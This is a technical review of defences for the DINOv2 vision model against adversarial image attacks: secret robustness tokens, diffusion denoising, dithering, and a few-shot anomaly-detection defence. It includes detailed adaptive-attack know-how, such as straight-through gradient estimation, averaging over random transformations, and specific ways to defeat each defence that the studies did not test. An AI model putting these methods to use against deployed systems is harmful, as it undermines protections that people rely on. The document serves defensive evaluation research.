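Newer work gives some support to a link between massive activations and robustness. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that these values move a network's representations away from points where its behaviour changes abruptly. When they set the four largest activations in a small ViT to zero, the share of its predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 38.8%. However, zeroing the largest activations also lowered clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so the model may have become easier to attack simply because it was damaged.

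None of these experiments tests the explanation directly on DINOv2. A direct test could hold the massive activations at their normal values, without adding any tokens, and repeat the attack. Fahradyan and colleagues note that fixing massive activations at their average barely affects a language model's performance, so this should harm DINOv2 much less than setting them to zero. If the attack still worked, disturbing these activations could not be its main mechanism.

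### What "white-box" means here

Pulfer and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box because the attacker knows the architecture, all the original weights and the training data. But the protected model also includes the tokens, which the attacker doesn't have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, defines a white-box evaluation as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. By that definition, the attacks in the table are transfer attacks from the public model to the protected one.

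The difference can be written as an inequality. Let $\delta_0$ be a change computed on the public model, and let the minimum below run over every change that the attack's limits allow:

$$\min_{\delta}\, \cos\big(f([r,x+\delta]),\, f(x)\big) \;\le\; \cos\big(f([r,x+\delta_0]),\, f(x)\big)$$

The Geneva group measured the right side, which averaged 0.92 for the ViT-B. An attacker who has the tokens can search for the left side, which could be much lower. As with the Zurich defences, the 50.0% accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against such an attacker. It can't be compared with the robust accuracies of FARE or DeACL, which come from attacks on the defended models.

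Elsewhere, Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge the role of secrecy. The paper's conclusion refers to attacks made without knowledge of the tokens, and their conference poster says the tokens improve robustness "when kept secret".

### Whether the tokens work as a key

A defence that relies on a secret can still be sound. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a key becomes public. *Sitatapatra* (2019) applies this principle to defences against adversarial attacks. Under the same principle, a company could publish the training method for its tokens and keep only the tokens secret.

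The senior researcher behind the tokens had already co-written a paper proposing a classifier with a secret component, *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018). The attacker in that paper knew the architecture and the data and could observe the outputs, but did not have the key. The paper called this setting "gray-box" and explicitly did not address white-box attacks. "Gray-box" would also be a better description of the setting in *Robustness Tokens*.

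A good key is hard to guess, and a nearly correct key should be of little use to an attacker. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) shuffles the pixels within each block of an image in a secret order, which serves as the key. A block of $n$ pixels has $n!$ possible orders, or about 21 trillion for 16 pixels. The secret tokens contain thousands of numbers and start from random values, so an attacker is very unlikely to reproduce them exactly.

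An attacker may not need to recover the exact secret tokens. The tokens start from random values, but a public objective then shapes them, and every successful training run produces nearly the same features on clean images. The defence therefore depends on whether an attack computed with one set of tokens also works against another. Two protected models would share all their weights and differ only in a few thousand numbers, so transfer is plausible. It isn't certain, because the unprotected model shares those weights too, and attacks computed on it transfer much less well.

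Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that, because the tokens are so quick to train, an attacker might train similar ones and use them to compute a better attack. They note that the defender can vary the number of tokens, the layers that receive them and the training settings. They leave the question of how much an attacker could infer to future research.

### Imitated tokens and known tokens

A straightforward test is missing, in which an attacker trains a new set of tokens, attacks the model that contains them and tries the resulting images on the defender's model. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls this kind of attacker "translucent-box", meaning one who knows the whole training process and uses it to build substitute models. This is close to the minimum that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends, which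 is to assume that an attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

Tests of earlier secret-key defences show how to make such an attack stronger. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) computed PGD attacks using 30 keys and also attacked a substitute model. An attacker could similarly train 30 sets of tokens, which would take about 186,000 gradient computations on batches of eight. Counted per image, that is still only about a twentieth of the FARE figure. The 2020 defence withstood the attacks in that study, but *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) warns that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence.

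Replacing leaked tokens would take few resources, but it would help only if attacks on the old tokens failed against the new ones. Secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker who can query the protected model many times and use its outputs to refine an adversarial image. *Sitatapatra* acknowledges this limitation for its own key but claims that the resulting attacks do not transfer to a system with a different key.

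Neither the Geneva study nor the Yale replication tested an attacker who knows the secret tokens or imitates them. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Geneva group, tests another DINOv2 defence against an adaptive attacker, but its main comparison leaves out the tokens.

The closest evidence on tokens known to the attacker comes from prompt tuning, a related method that adapts a frozen ViT to a new task by training extra tokens and a head. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) found that standard defences appeared to work against attacks computed without the tokens. When the attack included the tokens in every gradient step, robust accuracy fell to about 1%. The extra tokens change the function the network computes, so the original network's gradient can point in the wrong direction for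 an attack on the new one. The Geneva tests also used the original network's gradient.

Eskandar and colleagues then included the tokens when computing attacks during training as well, and reached a robust accuracy of about 40% against white-box attacks while training about 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. A similar change to *Robustness Tokens* would mean computing $x_{adv}$ on the protected model and updating it as the tokens change. Training would still take little compute, but the tokens might not be able to provide as much protection.

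Results from the prompt-tuning study suggest that ten tokens at the input would not be enough. With the same number of trained parameters, adding tokens to every layer gave much better robustness than adding them only at the input. The researchers attribute this to input tokens changing only what the feature extractor receives, which leaves the same vulnerable extractor in place. They also retrained the layer that turns patches into vectors, because the added tokens don't affect that step. The DINOv2 defence adds its tokens only at the input and leaves the patch layer unchanged.

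## Cleaning the input before DINOv2 sees it

A defender can also try to remove the attack from the image, without retraining the DINOv2 backbone or replacing existing heads. This can work only if the attack is more fragile than the image's content.

Researchers have tested diffusion denoising and dithering on DINOv2. They have also tested a defence for defect detection that randomly shifts the input and corrects the features. In at least some settings, all three appeared effective against attacks not designed to counter them. Attacks designed with the defence in mind usually did more damage, and each study left out an obvious way to make those attacks stronger.

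### Ordinary distortions and attacks

*Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of ordinary image processing and of attacks on DINOv2. The table gives its results for a frozen ViT-S on Pascal VOC photographs (classification and segmentation), indoor scenes (depth error in metres, where lower is better) and pictures of Oxford buildings (retrieval). The white-box PGD attack used 50 steps and a budget of 3/255. It ran through the task's head, except in retrieval, where it was a feature attack on the class token.

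| Change to the image | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 79.3 | 0.55 | 84.5 |
| JPEG compression, quality 85 | 94.6% | 78.6 | 0.57 | 84.6 |
| Blur | 94.5% | 76.1 | 0.65 | 84.9 |
| Conversion to grey | 94.4% | 78.7 | 0.59 | 83.8 |
| Rotation | 82.6% | 59.5 | 1.16 | 28.6 |
| Diffusion denoising, low noise | 95.5% | 79.0 | 0.58 | 83.8 |
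| Diffusion denoising, high noise | 80.6% | 61.3 | 0.79 | 62.0 |
| PGD, 3/255 | 0.0% | 10.5 | 6.41 | 0.5 |

Compression, blur and loss of colour had little effect on most of the four tasks, while PGD ruined performance on all of them. DINO's training includes random blur and colour changes, which may partly explain this resilience. Rotation, which the training does not include, did much more harm.

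If DINOv2 tolerates blur and an attack does not, blurring every image might destroy the attack with little loss of accuracy.

### Blocked and noisy gradients

A cleaning step can also seem to work because it disrupts the attacker's search. PGD follows the gradient of $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the input image, $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ is the loss that DINOv2 and its head produce on the cleaned image. If $g$ rounds pixel values to a few levels, a tiny change to $x$ usually leaves $g(x)$ unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

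An adaptive attacker gets round this by ignoring the cleaning step when computing the gradient, which works because a cleaned image still resembles the original. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives the approximation as

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This is the straight-through estimator. In the general version, the attacker runs the real cleaning step forwards and replaces it with any smooth approximation when working backwards. The approximation makes each attack step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation in both directions worked much less well, and it failed completely against one defence.

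If the cleaning step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over $m$ draws $t_1, \dots, t_m$ of that step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

Averaging over 100 draws makes the random error ten times smaller.

The paper tested these techniques on nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven depended on disrupted gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for one defence that transformed ImageNet photographs before classification.

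One warning sign that a defence has only disrupted the attacker's search for adversarial inputs is that a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, since extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker. Smooth cleaning steps such as blur give even less reason for confidence, because an attacker can often compute the gradient through them.

### Denoising with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The Geneva group used one trained on ImageNet to clean images for DINOv2. The defence first adds random noise to an image $x$:

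$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

The diffusion model then estimates the noise-free picture in a single step, and DINOv2 extracts features from this estimate. The added noise should mask the attack's faint pattern, so the diffusion model fills in a plausible photograph.

The setting $t$ determines the amount of noise. The researchers used $t = 10$ for low noise and $t = 396$ for high noise. If their model follows the common linear schedule of 1,000 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of about 6/255 at $t = 10$ and about 255/255 at $t = 396$, which equals the whole pixel range.

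So much noise also destroys parts of the picture. In one example, denoising removed a boat from a photograph, and the segmentation was empty. The larger ViT-L lost almost as much classification accuracy on clean images as the ViT-S (14.0 points compared with 14.3), and its depth error rose by 57%.

The next table gives results for the ViT-S under white-box PGD at 3/255. The attacker either ignored the denoiser or computed every gradient through it, using the same noise setting as the defence.

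| Defence | Attack | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | ignores the denoiser | 46.3% | 54.6 | 1.4 | 81.7 |
| Low noise | goes through the denoiser | 0.0% | 12.4 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| High noise | ignores the denoiser | 79.4% | 61.5 | 0.8 | 64.6 |
| High noise | goes through the denoiser | 64.5% | 52.4 | 1.1 | 54.6 |

Low-noise denoising offered no protection in any task when the attacker accounted for it. Even an attacker who ignored it could reduce classification accuracy to 2.2% with SIA. This attack applies random transformations to the image while optimizing the perturbation, so that the perturbation survives image processing.

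High-noise denoising held up much better, and Belousov and colleagues describe it as effective against every attack they tried. But the attack through the denoiser still lowered the defended model's score by 16 points, from 80.6% on clean images. Attacks computed at high noise did the most damage to high-noise denoising, although the paper's text describes them as ineffective against every defence. They were ineffective against the undefended model and the low-noise defence.

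A stronger attack may exist, because the researchers used only one random draw of noise for each of the 50 steps. Suppose a single draw gives the right direction for a pixel value 55% of the time. With their step size of 0.24/255, the value would drift by only about $50 \times 0.24 \times (0.55-0.45) = 1.2$ units of 1/255, well short of the 3 units the budget allows. If the gradient error is roughly normal, averaging 100 draws would give the right direction about 90% of the time, and the value would reach the limit in about 16 steps.

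The study did not test such averaging, so 64.5% is an upper limit on accuracy at a perturbation budget less than half the usual 8/255. Averaging might strengthen the attack only modestly, however. PGD with momentum, which averages out some of the noise by combining gradients from earlier steps, left accuracy at 67.0%, slightly higher than ordinary PGD did.

### What certified smoothing guarantees

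The diffusion defence derives from randomised smoothing, in which a classifier receives many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the class it predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the image below a certain Euclidean length can alter that class. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues later added a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy so that an ordinary classifier could recognise it.

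Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that the classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy. The guaranteed radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. An attack of length $r$ shifts the whole cloud by $r$. The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original image. After the shift, the class still wins on a noisy copy with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r < R$.

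With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 \approx 0.32$. A change of the full 8/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has length

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2,$$

about 38 times the radius. Spread evenly over the image, a length of 0.32 allows a change of only about 0.2/255 to each value.

More noise increases the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. If the high-noise setting in the diffusion study has $\sigma = 1$, a classifier that picks the correct class with probability 0.9 on noisy copies would have a radius of 1.28. Changing every pixel value by 3/255 gives a perturbation of length 4.6. To guarantee the answer against a perturbation that large, the classifier would have to pick the correct class on more than 99.9997% of noisy copies, and confirming this would take millions of copies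 for each image.

In their 2025 diffusion study, Belousov and colleagues used the denoising step from the certified method but reported neither a guaranteed radius nor a certified accuracy.

### Dithering

Running a diffusion model on every image takes a lot of computation. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov and colleagues tried a much simpler step, Floyd-Steinberg dithering, a method for reproducing photographs with very few shades. It goes through the image row by row, rounds each colour value to the nearest of $K$ levels, and adds the rounding error to neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. In the standard version, 7/16 of the error goes to the pixel on the right and the rest to three pixels in the row below.

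The following example has a single row of five grey pixels, each with a value of 0.30, and three levels: 0, 0.5 and 1. There is no row below, so all the error goes to the right.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value plus error from the left | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Rounded value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Error passed on | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

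The output averages 0.30, the same as the input, whereas plain rounding would turn every pixel into 0.5. If an attacker adds 3/255 to each pixel, the output does not change, but adding 4/255 changes the fourth pixel from 0 to 0.5 and the fifth from 0.5 to 0. Because the output stays constant between sudden jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which blocks PGD.

With two levels, dithering destroyed so much detail that the DINOv2 ViT-S classified only 27.5% of clean Pascal VOC images correctly, while using 20 levels left the attack almost intact. The researchers got the best balance with three to five levels, usually followed by a Gaussian blur to smooth out the dots.

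The table gives results on clean images, then under SIA, the strongest of the three attacks in most tests. The perturbation budget is 3/255, and the attacker has access to the backbone and head but ignores the cleaning step.

| Cleaning step | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% / 0.4% | 79.3 / 21.3 | 0.55 / 4.11 | 84.5 / 0.6 |
| Blur alone | 90.8% / 69.7% | 71.2 / 57.5 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 82.1 / 75.1 |
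| Three-level dithering | 91.7% / 75.2% | 73.0 / 60.8 | 0.59 / 0.87 | 77.1 / 72.0 |
| Three-level dithering and blur | 90.8% / 79.6% | 72.1 / 64.6 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 77.1 / 71.7 |
| High-noise diffusion | 80.6% / 79.4% | 61.3 / 61.5 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 62.0 / 58.2 |

Dithering with blur reduces clean performance much less than high-noise diffusion does. Its lead in classification under attack is meaningless because it amounts to a single image. The reported accuracies move in steps of about 0.13 points, which implies roughly 760 test images. Blur alone provides most of the protection. Adding dithering raised classification accuracy by about ten points but lowered the retrieval score.

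The group then tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. This attacker used the straight-through estimator and rounded the image to between 3 and 15 levels, either at every step or at about half of them. In the worst case for the defender, SIA lowered accuracy under three-level dithering with blur from 79.6% to 77.3%. Without blur, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 69.3% with three levels and from 55.4% to 45.9% with four.

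These small losses are weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker's search seems to have failed. Against three-level dithering with blur, an attack that rounded to three levels at every step left accuracy at 89.9%, almost the clean score. This attack modelled the defence more closely than one that ignored it, but did less damage. On the undefended model, rounding at every step raised accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 91.6%. The researchers say that constant rounding restricts the search too much. A likely reason is that a change of at most 3/255 seldom moves a pixel to another of three widely spaced levels, so the attacker computes almost the same gradient at each step.

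As the paper describes it, the adaptive attack also models the rounding but not the blur, although blur has an exact gradient that an attacker could easily use. Dithering preserves local average brightness, so blurring a dithered image gives nearly the same picture as blurring the original. The attacker could therefore apply both dithering and blurring when computing the loss, but treat the blur as the only step when computing the gradient. This is the general technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and the study did not try it.

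### Random shifts and corrected features

A defect detection system learns what a product should look like from a few normal examples and flags anything unusual. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, attacked AnomalyDINO, a detector of this kind. AnomalyDINO stores the DINOv2 patch tokens of the normal examples. For a new photograph, it measures the cosine distance from each patch token to the nearest stored one. It then averages the largest 1% of these distances, and a high average suggests a defect.

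The first version of the study used FGSM and had no defence. A revised version added a stronger attack and a defence in two parts:

- PatchShift scores the image as it is and in seven randomly shifted copies. The shifts are at most 7 pixels in each direction, half the width of a patch. The median of the eight scores for each region then replaces the original score. Shifting should help because the attacker computed the change for one particular division into patches.
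- FeaturePurifier is a small network that corrects the patch tokens after DINOv2 has computed them. It learns from noisy and attacked copies of the normal examples to restore the clean tokens, and to leave clean tokens as they are.

The next table shows results on MVTec-AD, a dataset of 15 kinds of industrial object and texture. The score is the probability, in per cent, that the detector rates a defective item as more unusual than a normal one, so guessing gives 50. The attack was PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. It used the DINOv2 ViT-S backbone and a small substitute network that approximated the nearest-neighbour distances. The attack did not take the defence into account.

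| Normal examples per category | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean | 96.5 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| No defence, attacked | 20.8 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 23.5 |
| Defence, clean | 96.4 | 96.8 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Defence, attacked | 65.1 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 82.6 |

Without the defence, the detector scored far below 50 under attack, which means that it usually ranked good items as more suspicious than defective ones. The defence repaired much of this damage with almost no loss of performance on clean images, and it improved with more examples.

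The scores behind this average vary widely between products. With four examples, the defended detector scored 99.9 on attacked images of leather but 24.1 on screws, where it still got the ranking backwards. FeaturePurifier contributed most to detection, scoring 78.4 on its own compared with 53.7 for PatchShift. PatchShift mainly helped to locate the defects, raising the localisation score from 52.8 to 64.4 out of 100 when added to FeaturePurifier.

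Khan and Krawczyk also ran an adaptive attack through the whole defence, averaging each gradient over ten random shifts and using a smooth approximation of the shifting. The next table compares this attack with ordinary PGD at the same budget of 8/255, using four normal examples. VisA and MPDD are other industrial datasets.

| Dataset | Detection, PGD | Detection, adaptive | Localisation, PGD | Localisation, adaptive |
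|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 76.2 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| VisA | 61.8 | 62.5 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| MPDD | 59.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 52.1 |

The adaptive attack lowered detection on MVTec-AD by nine points, which erased the new defence's apparent lead over PatchGuard. PatchGuard is an adversarially trained detector that had scored 68.3 on the same dataset under PGD at 8/255. However, it needs the full training set, while the DINOv2 detector used four examples.

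This is the most thorough adaptive test of the three, and the defended detector still did better than the undefended one. The researchers' conclusion that disrupted gradients cannot explain the result is too strong, because the adaptive attack did less damage on VisA than the attack that ignored the defence, especially in localisation. This suggests that the adaptive attack's search was poor.

The substitute network is another possible weakness of the attack. The researchers used one because they considered nearest-neighbour search unsuitable for gradients. But when the set of stored tokens is fixed, the distance to the nearest one has a gradient except where two stored tokens tie for nearest. An attacker could use this gradient to raise or lower the detector's score directly, without a substitute network.

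Larger backbones did worse with this defence. On MVTec-AD, with four normal examples and ordinary PGD at 8/255, the detection scores were 76.2 for the ViT-S, 68.0 for the ViT-B and 69.8 for the ViT-L. The localisation scores were 64.4, 51.3 and 46.1, respectively. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that deeper networks amplify small changes to the image. The defence may also have worked best with the smallest model because the purifier grew with the backbone but was still trained on only four examples.

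Dithering showed the opposite pattern in image retrieval. With three levels and no blur, the score under SIA at 3/255 was 72.0 for the ViT-S, 82.8 for the ViT-B and 88.9 for the ViT-L, which matches the ViT-L's undefended score on clean images. Belousov and colleagues ran this comparison only with attacks that ignored the dithering, so it may reflect how well larger models recognise dithered images more than how well they resist an attacker who knows about the dithering.
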